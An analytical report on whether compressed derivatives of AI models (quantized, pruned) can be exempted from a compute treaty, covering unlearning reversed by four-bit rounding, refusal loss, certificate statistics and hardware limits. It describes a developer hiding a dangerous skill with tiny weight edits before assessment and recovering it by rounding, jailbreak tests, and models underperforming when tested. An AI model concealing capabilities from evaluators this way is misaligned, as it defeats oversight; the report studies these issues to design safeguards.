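Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that ordinary rounding of a model's weights can undo unlearning. Models unlearned with methods that protect other abilities kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and this rose to 83 percent after four-bit rounding. Eight-bit rounding made little difference.

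In one experiment, researchers used unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter novels. Before unlearning, the model scored 99.8 on a measure of how closely its continuations of passages from the books matched the originals. Unlearning reduced this score to 13.0, and eight-bit rounding left it at 12.4, but four-bit rounding raised it to 75.6. Four-bit rounding also raised the model's score on questions about related material it was meant to retain, from 33.7 to 51.3, because unlearning had damaged that knowledge too.

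This happens because the edits are small. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.137 to 0.128. On a four-bit grid with a step of 0.1, both values round to 0.1, so the edit disappears. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that eight-bit steps are about 16 times smaller. With a step of 0.00625, the old weight rounds to 0.1375 and the new one to 0.125, so most of the edit survives.

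A few weights lie so close to a rounding boundary that a tiny edit pushes them across it. If the weights are spread evenly between grid values, a shift of 0.009 changes the four-bit value of 9 percent of them. The rest round to the same values as they would have without unlearning, so the rounded model ends up close to a rounded copy of the original.

Calibration doesn't prevent this. On a set of news articles, one unlearned model's score for word-for-word recall rose from 14.1 to 33.8 after plain rounding, and to 33.7 with AWQ and 33.2 with GPTQ, which both use calibration data.

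Whether this counts as a rise in capability depends on the reference model. On both measures of forgotten material, none of the rounded models did better than a rounded copy of the model before unlearning. An inspector would therefore find no increase over the original model, but would see recall of the novels rise from 13.0 to 75.6 if the reference were the unlearned version.

*DurableUn* (2026) later confirmed the problem on a different benchmark. It tested seven methods of making a model forget material and found that four-bit rounding again exposed what had been forgotten, while eight-bit rounding did not. The method that produced the most thorough forgetting also had the worst recovery ratio, 18.9. General ability barely changed, so a broad test would have missed the recovery.

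Most of the proposed fixes make the edits larger and concentrate them in fewer places. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and changed only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. With one method, the fix reduced recall of the novels after four-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4. But it also reduced the score for related material the model should have kept from 51.3 to 35.5. With another method, truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

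More recent fixes seem better at keeping forgotten knowledge from returning after rounding. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the edits in selected layers so that more of the changed weights round to a different four-bit value. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports less recovery of forgotten knowledge under both AWQ and GPTQ, without a loss of retained knowledge. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), four-bit rounding still raised the score for knowledge of the forgotten news articles from about 19.4 to 28.8, but the rise hardly matters because a rounded model that had never trained on the articles scored 35.4.

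These experiments mostly concern books, news and invented facts. *KUDA* (2026) is more relevant to a treaty because it includes WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The hazardous knowledge it removed did not return after rounding to eight or four bits, though four-bit rounding made the model somewhat less useful in general. So unlearning can survive rounding, though inspectors can't assume that it will.

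### Losing a safeguard without gaining ability

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. This training doesn't remove the underlying knowledge, so a compressed model that refuses less often can give more dangerous help than the original, even if it has slightly less knowledge.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for cases like this in 51 combinations of models and formats. The six models had at most about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2, rounded with GPTQ.

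Seven of those nine cases were among the 11 models compressed with AWQ or GPTQ. None were among the 22 llama.cpp files in formats of four or more bits, though Kadadekar rejected one of these for other reasons. Two AI models judged the answers, no human checked their judgments, and the quality scores mostly measured similarity to reference texts. The audit therefore shows that good writing is a poor guide to safety, but it is weaker evidence about models whose scores on a difficult exam stay the same.

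Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used stricter controls on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. One test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and measured how often the model continued into harmful content. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, plain four-bit rounding raised the rate from 18.0 to 24.2 percent, as scored by an AI judge. When Kaya labelled replies himself, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide range of uncertainty (6.0 to 33.4).

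The other test used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into helping. At four bits, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights complied with 34.8 percent of these prompts, down from 45.0 percent. It also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

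To test whether any disturbance of the weights would have the same effect, Kaya added errors of the same size in shuffled or random patterns. Their average effect was close to zero. When he scaled the real rounding errors up or down, the behavior changed almost in proportion, and reversing their sign reversed the effect. The effect therefore depended on the specific pattern of errors, and nobody can work out that pattern from the number of bits.

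The two studies even found opposite effects on the same model. Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights refused 21 to 23 points less often after GPTQ or AWQ, while Kaya's plainly rounded version complied less with jailbreaks. The methods and prompts differ, so both results could be right. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can either weaken or strengthen refusals, and Kaya cites a 2025 audit of 66 quantized models that found no method consistently safest. Eight-bit rounding looks safer, since in Kaya's tests it changed some individual answers but had no clear effect on the overall rates.

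A safe harbor conditioned only on capability would exempt Kadadekar's worst cases as long as the models were no more capable than before. How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. Kaya points out that someone with the weights can remove the safety training directly, so weaker refusals add little for a determined attacker with a downloaded model. Weaker refusals matter more when a company runs the model for the public and compresses it to save money, because many users then have no other way around the refusals. An agreement that relies on refusals needs a separate comparison of refusal rates for each compressed version.

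### Can the type of operation predict a rise?

Knowing that a model has only undergone ordinary quantization is good evidence that its average ability has not risen much. Kurtić and colleagues report 36 average scores for compressed models, on either academic test sets or the reasoning tests. Nine of these, all from eight-bit models, are higher than the original model's, by at most 0.7 points. All 12 four-bit averages are lower. On individual tests, no score rose by more than 2 points, and some of the rises were on a math competition where scores are uncertain by about 5 points or more. Some of the rises may be real gains, but they would be small.

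Expert pruning is less predictable. Four of the 16 scores for pruned models in the table above are higher than the original's, by up to 2.6 points, while others are more than 10 points lower. A general average would be a poor safeguard because the operator's calibration text partly determines which skills the model keeps.

These comparisons all concern general knowledge, mathematics, programming and tool use. Almost none directly measure the abilities it would be most important for a treaty to limit, such as planning a biological attack. It seems reasonable to expect the same pattern for those abilities, but LASER's gains on facts that were uncommon in the training data suggest that rare knowledge may behave differently.

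The causes of the large rises can't be identified from the name of the operation alone. With LASER, someone chose the settings by looking at test scores. With unlearning, rounding erased small edits in the reference model. Fixed settings guard against the LASER problem, but guarding against the unlearning problem requires knowing how the developer made the reference model.

A developer could also exploit unlearning by suppressing a dangerous skill with tiny changes to the model's weights before the assessment, then rounding the weights to four bits afterwards to recover the skill. Regulators could make this harder by doing this rounding themselves during the original assessment, in each format they plan to exempt, and basing the model's controls on the most capable version they find.

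## Can tests certify that capability has not risen?

Tests can show that a derivative's score on a particular benchmark has not risen by more than a stated margin. Showing this for a margin of one point usually takes thousands of questions, and the result covers only the skills the benchmark tests.

Researchers who compress models usually test something easier, which is whether the original and compressed models' scores on the same questions differ by a statistically significant amount, meaning more than chance would normally produce. If the scores don't, the researchers often describe the two models as equally good.

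A small test rarely finds a statistically significant difference, even when the models really differ. Suppose a derivative is really 3 percentage points better than its reference model, and exactly one of the two models answers correctly on 10 percent of questions. With 100 questions, a standard significance test would miss the rise at least three times out of four. If "no significant difference" earned an exemption, operators would have a reason to test as little as possible.

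*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equal. The paper also collected 1,707 comparisons between quantized models and their originals. About 70 percent were inconclusive, because the test found no significant difference but was too small to show that the scores were within 2 points of each other.

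### Putting the burden of proof on the applicant

Drug regulators have the same problem with generic medicines. A manufacturer could easily run a trial too small to detect a difference from the original drug. Regulators therefore assume the difference is too large until the manufacturer collects enough data to reject that assumption.

A non-increase certificate can work the same way, except that only a rise matters. The inspector assumes the derivative is better than its reference model by at least the margin, and the operator has to disprove that.

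Both models answer the same N questions. Let G be the number of questions that only the derivative gets right (gains) and L the number that only the reference model gets right (losses). Then:

change = (G − L) / N

standard error = √((G + L)/N − change²) / √N

upper bound = change + 1.645 × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the measured change. The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95 percent bound. If inspectors repeated the test many times with new questions of the same kind, the bound would be above the true change about 95 percent of the time. The derivative passes if the bound is below the margin.

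Suppose the margin is 1 point, and on 1,000 questions the derivative gains 40 answers and loses 48:

change = −8 / 1,000 = −0.8 points

standard error = √(0.088 − 0.000064) / √1,000 ≈ 0.938 points

upper bound = −0.8 + 1.645 × 0.938 ≈ +0.74 points

The derivative passes. With the same rates of gain and loss on only 200 questions, the standard error is 2.10 points and the bound is about +2.65, so the derivative fails and the applicant is now worse off with a small test.

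The calculation depends on comparing the models question by question. If the reference model got 600 of the 1,000 questions right, the derivative got 592. An inspector who knew only these totals would have to treat them as scores from two separate exams, which raises the standard error to 2.19 points and the bound to +2.8. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) make the same point about detecting losses from compression in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, and estimate that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

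The formula is unreliable when very few answers change. If both models get exactly the same 50 questions right, it gives a standard error and a bound of zero, but an exact calculation shows that the derivative could still gain on up to 5.8 percent of such questions. A treaty should therefore require exact methods for small counts.

### How many questions a certificate needs

The derivative in the example passed partly because its measured score fell. If it had been exactly as good as the reference model, with the same share of changed answers, it would have passed only about 28 percent of the time. To give an equally good derivative an 80 percent chance of passing, the test needs this many questions:

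N = (1.645 + 0.84)² × p / m²

Here p is the share of questions that only one of the models gets right, and m is the margin. With p at 8.8 percent and m at 1 percentage point, N is about 5,400.

Singh uses this formula to certify that a score has moved by less than the margin in either direction. That requires passing two tests, and an equally good derivative would pass both only about 60 percent of the time, rather than 80 percent. The 80 percent figure is right for a one-sided condition.

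The table applies the formula to the median disagreement rates that Singh found. Besides MMLU, it covers GSM8K (math word problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

| Benchmark | Questions that only one model gets right | Needed for a 1-point margin | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 8,656 | 2,164 | 962 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | about 4,700 | 1,184 | about 530 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | about 3,000 | 749 | about 330 |
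| All benchmarks in the collection | 12.0% | 7,420 | 1,855 | 825 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs fewer questions, because quantization changes fewer of the results.

Many benchmarks are too short for a tight margin. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tests models on the American law-school entrance exam, treats one official test's 77 questions as too few for a 2-point margin and uses a set of 1,037 instead. SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, has 500 tasks. At a 1-point margin, an equally good derivative would have an 80 percent chance of passing only if its results differed from the original model's on no more than about four tasks.

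Even an unmodified model's results change more often than that. Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B with the same weights, then tried other software and hardware. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of its results changed, which would be about 7 to 14 tasks out of 500.

### Choosing the margin

The operator and the regulator have to agree on the margin before anyone sees the scores. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points and discloses that it was chosen after the data had been seen. Choosing the margin afterward may be acceptable in exploratory research, but in a treaty it would let the applicant pick a margin the derivative already meets.

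With a wide enough margin, almost any two results count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, uses a margin of 10 points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still counted as equivalent. Ten points may be reasonable for comparing two languages, but few governments would ignore a 10-point rise on a test of weapons knowledge.

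*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one. A certificate could include this bound alongside a pass or fail. If each certificate recorded its bound, such as +0.74, regulators could later tighten the margin to half a point and see at once which derivatives needed another test.

Since the agreement limits training, it would make sense to base the margin on how much extra training would produce the same rise. Suppose the score on some test rises at a steady rate of 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. One point then corresponds to 10^0.1 ≈ 1.26 times as much compute, or 26 percent more. If governments wanted to exempt only rises worth less than 5 percent more compute, the margin would be about 0.2 points. Certifying that a rise is within that margin would take around 120,000 questions, at the rate of changed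 answers in the worked example.

### Passing many benchmarks at once

To count as similarly safe under the European Commission's code of practice, a model must score no higher than the model it is compared with on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. If "negligible" meant zero, an equally capable derivative would fail about half the benchmarks by chance. An unmodified copy could fail too. When Kübler and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B to an older type of chip, its score on one reasoning test rose by 0.53 points.

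A positive margin helps, but requiring a pass on every benchmark remains demanding. Suppose a harmless derivative has a 90 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests. Its chance of passing all of them is:

0.9^20 ≈ 12 percent

Real benchmarks overlap, so the true figure would probably be higher. But to have a 90 percent chance of passing 20 independent tests, the derivative would need a 99.5 percent chance of passing each one, which requires about twice as many questions per test.

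The alternative is to allow a wider margin. With 1,000 questions per test and the rate of changed answers from the example, the margin must be about 2.7 points for an equally good derivative to have a 90 percent chance of passing one test, and 3.9 points for it to have the same chance of passing all 20.

Requiring a derivative to pass every test gives strong protection. If it has really risen by the margin on even one test, it has at most about a 5 percent chance of getting the certificate. If passing any one of the 20 tests were enough, a derivative that had risen by the margin on all of them would get the certificate 64 percent of the time. Unlimited retries cause the same problem, because with fresh questions each time, such a derivative would have a better than even chance of passing a given test at least once in 14 attempts. A safe harbor should therefore limit the number of attempts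 or combine the data from all of them.

Pooling the questions from many benchmarks into one score gives much tighter bounds. Kübler and colleagues tested compressed versions of several models on a pool of more than 20,000 questions. Applying the upper-bound formula to their published results shows that every compressed version would pass a margin of half a point. The highest bound is about +0.35, for an eight-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. A strict certificate for ordinary quantization is therefore achievable today for general ability.

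But pooling can hide a rise in one dangerous skill. Suppose 200 of 20,000 pooled questions concern biological weapons, and the derivative's score on those 200 rises by 10 points. That is 20 more right answers, which raises the pooled score by only 0.1 points.

Kübler and colleagues also propose a test that picks out the most striking fall on any single benchmark. Inspectors could reverse it to pick out the most striking rise. This would be a useful warning, but the test detects a difference only when there is enough evidence of one, so it could easily miss a rise on a small benchmark.

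A better design would set one narrow margin for pooled general ability and a separate margin for each dangerous capability. With four dangerous capabilities, a derivative would have to pass five tests instead of 20. If it had a 98 percent chance of passing each test, it would have about a 90 percent chance of passing all five, and a small random rise in its history or grammar score would no longer block the certificate.

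Realistic tests of dangerous capabilities tend to be small because experts have to write and grade long tasks. If an evaluation has 40 pass-or-fail tasks and 10 percent of the results change, the standard error is 5 points. Even if gains and losses cancel exactly, the upper bound on the change in score is about +8 points. Running each task several times reduces the randomness within each task but doesn't make up for having so few tasks. Governments would have to pay for larger test sets or accept wide margins on dangerous capabilities, where they least want them.

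### What benchmarks can miss

A benchmark can't show improvement once the reference model has a perfect score. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Kimi K2 Thinking answered every question on an official test correctly, so any derivative of it would automatically pass a non-increase test on that exam. A benchmark can also miss improvement when both models fail every task, because the derivative may be much closer to succeeding than the reference model.

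Some ways to save money on testing make a rise in capability harder to detect. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers. On 5,604 questions it was either right every time or wrong every time. They suggest dropping these, which nearly halves the benchmark while keeping most of the questions that compression affects. This works well for finding losses. But a new ability would show up most clearly on questions the original model always gets wrong, so an inspector looking for a rise in capability should keep those. Dropping the questions it always gets right is safer, since the derivative can only lose points on them.

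Scores also depend on how well evaluators run the test. Singh describes a case in which changing the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text raised its GSM8K score from 23.2 to 56.6 percent, although the text was the same. An operator who used different rules for the two models could hide a large rise in capability.

Testing errors can also help an applicant by making a compressed model look weaker than it is. When Kübler and colleagues tested a four-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B, its average score fell from 57.2 to 17.7 percent. They suspect a bug in the software that ran it, because the drop was much smaller in a check with other software. The low score would easily have passed a rule that only forbids an increase, so inspectors should investigate an unexpectedly large fall before they issue a certificate.

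Evaluators also have to put equal effort into drawing out what each model can do. Suppose the reference model scores 55 at first and 60 after a week of work on its prompts and tools, while the derivative scores 57 without that work. Comparing 57 with 60 suggests that capability fell, but the derivative scores 2 points higher when neither model has had the extra work. The European Commission's code requires evaluators to at least match the methods that a relevant attacker would use, including prompts, tools and further training where appropriate. A non-increase test should apply the same methods to both models.

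Refusals cause a similar problem, since a model that refuses to answer questions about weapons gets a low score whether or not it could answer them. Under the code, evaluation teams should, where appropriate, have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. For a derivative, the operator would have to compress that version in the same way and give evaluators the result as well. More generally, a model may underperform when tested, so a low score doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

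The derivative may also change after the test. Since MIRI's draft requires no approval for small training runs, a pruned model that lost 10 points on some skill could legally regain them within days, and perhaps gain more. Evaluators can roughly estimate this risk by giving both models the same short round of fine-tuning and comparing them again. They can't try every dataset, so a certificate should lapse when someone trains the derivative further. It should cover only the exact version the evaluators tested, which must also be the version the operator releases.

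No set of tests covers every skill. Singh's figures come from English-language benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong, and he gives no sample sizes for essays, plans or other open-ended work. The same statistics can be applied to graded answers by replacing p with the variance of the change in grade, but somebody would have to measure that variance for each type of task. For a skill nobody has thought to test, an inspector can rely only on the type of operation and on how closely the derivative matches the original.

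### Requiring the same outputs

A stricter certificate would require the derivative to produce statistically the same text as the reference model. An identical model has identical abilities, so nobody would need to list the dangerous ones.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. In their main experiments, they gave two models the same 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article to continue, and collected an average of ten continuations per prompt from each. They then compared pairs of continuations position by position and counted the matching tokens:

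distance = average matches within model A + average matches within model B − 2 × average matches between A and B

If two continuations from the same model match in 12 places on average, and continuations from different models match in 11, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 11 = 2 before scaling. If the models are the same, the distance should be close to zero. The test reports a difference when the distance is larger than chance would normally produce.

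With false alarms limited to 5 percent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across various changes to the model, including quantization and hidden watermarks in the text. It detected conversion from 32-bit to 16-bit weights much less often. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

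Used as a certificate, this test wrongly puts the burden of proof on the inspector. It assumes that the models are the same, so a derivative passes if the inspector collects too little text to prove otherwise. With enough text, practically every lossy derivative fails, however harmless. Suppose the original answers "yes" to some question 50 percent of the time and the derivative 51 percent. With 250 answers from each model, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, so the test would probably miss the 1-point difference. With 100,000 answers from each, the standard error falls to 0.22 points and the test would almost certainly detect it.

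Like the KL divergence, the distance doesn't show which model is better. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that it explained only about 39 percent of the variation in how far apart the models' accuracies were.

A margin would fix the burden of proof. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, measure how much the two models' probabilities for the next token overlap. If the original gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the derivative gives them 0.66, 0.25 and 0.09, the overlap is the sum of the smaller values:

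0.66 + 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.95

Helcig and colleagues generally ask for an average overlap of at least 0.99. Four-bit models can fall well short of this even when their scores barely drop. One four-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B kept 99.9 percent of the original's average score but had an overlap of only 0.954. With their own method, which varies precision by layer, the researchers needed about 5 to 6.6 bits per weight to meet their target on four models.

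An overlap of 0.99 guarantees that ability changes by at most 1 percent only when answers are one token long. For 100-token answers, an overlap of 0.99 at every step guarantees only a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) that the two models' answers agree throughout. In practice most differences are harmless. When Helcig and colleagues compared a 5.7-bit model with its original token by token, 98.1 percent of the top choices were identical, and the rest were mostly changes of style. High overlap is therefore good supporting evidence, especially for untested skills, but it can't replace tests of dangerous capabilities.

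An exact conversion can fail a test of identical outputs if the inspector runs the two files on different machines. Experiments cited in *API-TAIL* (2026) show that different serving software can also cause a failure. Gao and colleagues partly addressed this by accepting a match with either the full-precision model or a 16-bit version. For an exact conversion, comparing the weights directly is simpler and more reliable.

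Model equality testing is more useful after certification, to check that a company is running the certified derivative. The inspector can use the recomputation check to produce the same four-bit file, run it, and compare its answers with those of the company's public service. The two models are supposed to be identical, so any difference beyond the effects of software and hardware is suspicious.

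Gao and colleagues ran this kind of check on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Another method, in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), needs only one answer per prompt from the service and compares it with many answers from the inspector's own copy. According to *DiFR* (2025), this method typically requires 100 answers from the copy and access to token probabilities.

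### Who should run the tests, and what they cost

A company that wants an exemption benefits if the reference model does well and the derivative does badly. It could influence both results through small choices about prompts, software and scoring, so an independent evaluator should test both models. The EU code, however, leaves this comparison to the company.

Running the benchmarks is fairly cheap for a large company. Suppose there are 20 benchmarks of 5,000 questions, and the model writes 2,000 tokens per question. That makes 200 million tokens. For a model that uses all of its trillion weights for every token:

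2 × 10^8 tokens × 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token = 4 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 200 times the computation used for the calibrated quantization estimated earlier. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100 chips, it would take around seven hours, although generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. Running the reference model takes the same amount of computation again.

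Expert time probably costs more. Under the European Commission's code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, and evaluators should have, for example, a relevant doctorate or three years' experience in the field. A hobbyist who wants to round a public model to four bits can't pay for that much expert time.

Most people don't need their own test. If the recipe is fixed and the recomputation check works, everyone who follows the recipe gets the same file with the same hash. The developer or a regulator could have that file tested once, and the certificate would cover every identical copy. Only operators who wanted an unusual recipe would have to pay for a new evaluation.

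Evaluators could also reuse the reference model's answers, which would halve the computation. But if the reference model scored too low by chance, every later derivative would look more capable by comparison than it should, and a score that was too high would make the test easier for all of them to pass. Averaging several runs would reduce this problem.

Singh recommends that developers release the results for each question, so that others can repeat the calculation. The files take up only a few megabytes. For dangerous subjects, evaluators could publish the question numbers and whether each model answered correctly, while keeping the questions secret. Keeping them secret would also stop operators from using the test questions as calibration data.

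### How small rises could accumulate

A margin allows small real rises, which can add up over successive conversions, so inspectors should compare every derivative with the model that regulators originally assessed, not with the one before it. Suppose each conversion raises a model's score by half a point, and inspectors use 10,000 questions, a 1-point margin and the rate of changed answers from the worked example. The first derivative then has about a 52 percent chance of passing. The second, which scores 1 point above the original, has a 5 percent chance.

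The original scores have to remain the baseline even if regulators later fully assess a derivative. Otherwise the operator could register the improved version as a new reference model and get a fresh margin.

Operators can also use up the margin by making many derivatives from the same original. In one of Singh's experiments, a 3-billion-weight Llama model was quantized with GPTQ five times, each time using a different random sample from the same collection of web text, and its MMLU scores varied by 6.4 points. If an operator submitted a hundred versions, each with a true rise of exactly 1 point, about five would pass a 1-point test by luck.

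Fixing the seed for the calibration sample would remove most of this freedom. For recipes that leave more choices open, the safe harbor could limit how many derivatives an operator may submit per reference model, or require stronger evidence as the number grows. With 20 submissions, for example, inspectors could replace the 95 percent bound with a 99.75 percent one, which would keep the chance of wrongly certifying any of them at or below 5 percent.

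## What if compression makes a dangerous model easy to run?

A derivative can pass every capability test and still be more dangerous than its reference model, because more people can run it in more places. Suppose a model can help plan a cyberattack but needs a rack of data-center chips. A compressed copy gives slightly worse advice and runs on one office server. A safe harbor that requires only that capability has not risen would exempt the copy, even though far more people can afford the server and inspectors would have a much harder time finding it.

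Compression also lets the same hardware run more copies. If one copy of a model takes up 18 chips, 18,000 chips can run 1,000 copies. If compression reduces that to five chips per copy, the same hardware can run 3,600. For harms that depend on volume, such as email fraud, the number of copies may matter more than a point or two of accuracy.

### Getting under the hardware limit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires large clusters of AI chips to be in declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor them. A cluster counts as large if its computing speed or its chips' memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes. Smaller clusters may stay where they are, unmonitored, as long as nobody uses them for prohibited training.

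The table shows what a model with 700 billion weights needs at different precisions. Its prices are based on about $31,000 per chip, from Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | H100s needed | Cost of the chips | Largest model that fits in 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,400 GB | 18 | about $560,000 | 640 billion weights |
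| 8 | 700 GB | 9 | about $280,000 | 1.28 trillion |
| 4 | 350 GB | 5 | about $160,000 | 2.56 trillion |

At 16 bits, the model needs a monitored cluster. Rounding its weights to eight bits brings it under the limit, and at four bits the unmonitored cluster could hold three copies.

These figures leave out working memory, which stores the text the model is processing, and the scale factors stored with the rounded weights. With both included, the four-bit version would probably need six chips instead of five, which is still far below the limit.

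Combining operations brings even larger models under the limit. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at four bits per weight it takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, slightly over the limit. If nearly all its weights are in its experts, deleting a quarter of the experts would reduce that to about 1,050 gigabytes.

Running the compressed model on a small cluster would not break the draft treaty. Compression only moves the model from monitored to unmonitored hardware. Scher and colleagues set the memory limit to prevent people from spreading an illegal training run across many small clusters. They want existing models to remain usable and accept that nobody can stop the use of weights that are already public.

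How much this matters depends on which models exist when the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that running existing models didn't obviously seem enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They say that if somebody has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments will have to control inference as well as training. They expect this to require more invasive measures, and say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is misusing an old one.

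Compression can also make a slow, unmonitored setup fast enough for everyday use. The memory limit counts only the memory attached to AI chips, so even without compression, someone could evade it by keeping the 16-bit weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is slower. To produce each token, the machine has to read all the weights the model uses for that token. Suppose a model uses 32 billion weights per token, as Kimi K2 does, and the memory delivers 400 gigabytes per second. At 16 bits, the machine reads 64 gigabytes per token and produces at most about six tokens per second. At four bits, it reads 16 gigabytes per token and could produce up to 25 tokens per second.

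### Two tries for the price of one

The tests in the previous section compare two models on the same number of attempts. Someone with a fixed budget can make more attempts with a cheaper model. Suppose the original solves a difficult task 30 percent of the time, while a derivative that costs half as much to run solves it 28 percent of the time. The price of one attempt with the original buys two with the derivative:

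chance that at least one of two tries succeeds = 1 − 0.72² ≈ 48 percent

The derivative passes a non-increase test because it succeeds less often per attempt, but it is much better per dollar. At a quarter of the original's price, it can make four attempts for the cost of one, and a 28 percent success rate would give a 73 percent chance of at least one success. It would still match the original for the same money if its success rate fell to about 16.3 percent.

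This calculation assumes that the user can recognize a success. That is easy for a program meant to break into a test server, but harder for a plan to grow a dangerous virus, because checking each attempt would take laboratory work. If a failed attempt wastes $10,000 of materials, cutting the price of the model's answer from $2 to $1 barely lowers the cost of each attempt. Failures can also alert the victim, so an attacker may get only one try.

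The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. A model often fails the same task every time, in which case a second try adds nothing. Suppose the derivative always solves 20 percent of tasks, solves another 16 percent half the time, and never solves the rest. Its average is still 28 percent, but two tries solve only 32 percent of tasks:

20 + 16 × 0.75 = 32 percent

In Kübler and colleagues' repeated runs, nearly half the questions had the same outcome every time, so the 48 percent figure is closer to an upper limit than a typical result.

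Still, research on repeated attempts suggests that the effect can be large. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos review some of it in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. On one math benchmark, taking ten times as many samples from a model and picking the best improved results about as much as using five times the training compute. If the same relationship holds for smaller steps, doubling the number of samples is worth:

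5^(log₁₀ 2) ≈ 1.6 times the training compute

Their figures for a coding benchmark give almost the same answer. There, using 1,000 times the inference compute reduced the training compute needed by more than a factor of 100. By this measure, a derivative that performed equally well per attempt but cost half as much to run would give a user on a fixed budget the equivalent of about 60 percent more training compute. A non-increase test with a margin of a fraction of a point would not detect this gain.

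Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting unusually heavy inference toward the training threshold. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute on each request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. So a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run at 1,000 times the normal compute per request would count as a 10^26 model. They acknowledge that such heavy use may be too expensive to be common, and that regulators would struggle to monitor it across the hundreds of models involved. The rule would also do little about compression, because doubling the number of tries is far below the range it targets.

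*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year, through competition, better hardware and better algorithms. At that rate, prices halve every four to five months, so a derivative that costs half as much to run only reaches a price that would have arrived four to five months later anyway. But a treaty that restricted new models and better chips would slow the general decline, and compression would then account for a larger share of the remaining price reductions.

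### How quickly leading abilities reach ordinary hardware

The research institute Epoch AI used data up to August 2025 to compare the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any size. The gaming-card models trailed by about 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, 6 months on a composite index and 12 months on a ranking based on users' preferences. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion weights, scored 74 percent on GPQA's science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, one of the leading models of December 2024, had scored 75 percent.

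The newer card in the comparison, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. EXAONE 4.0's weights would take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits but take up about 17 at four bits, so the model fits on the card only because of quantization.

Epoch's method gives a general estimate of the difference this makes. It converts the card's capacity to 29.8 binary gigabytes, then sets aside 6.6 for the text being processed and 2 for other software. The remaining 21.2 can hold about 40 billion four-bit weights but only about 11 billion 16-bit weights. A text of 20,000 tokens takes up about 15 gigabytes, so the largest four-bit model that fits alongside it has around 25 billion weights.

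The gaming-card models that caught up with o1 were small from the start, not compressed versions of it. Epoch attributes their progress partly to distillation, which a safe harbor would exclude. It also warns that developers may tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use could be longer.

Compression alone does much less to make a large model easy to run. Going from 16 bits to four cuts a model to a quarter of its size, and deleting half its experts almost halves it again. Together they would take the 700-billion-weight model from 1,400 gigabytes to roughly 175, which is still more than five times the memory of an RTX 5090. Rounding to even fewer bits can shrink it further, but Epoch notes that this tends to reduce output quality significantly.

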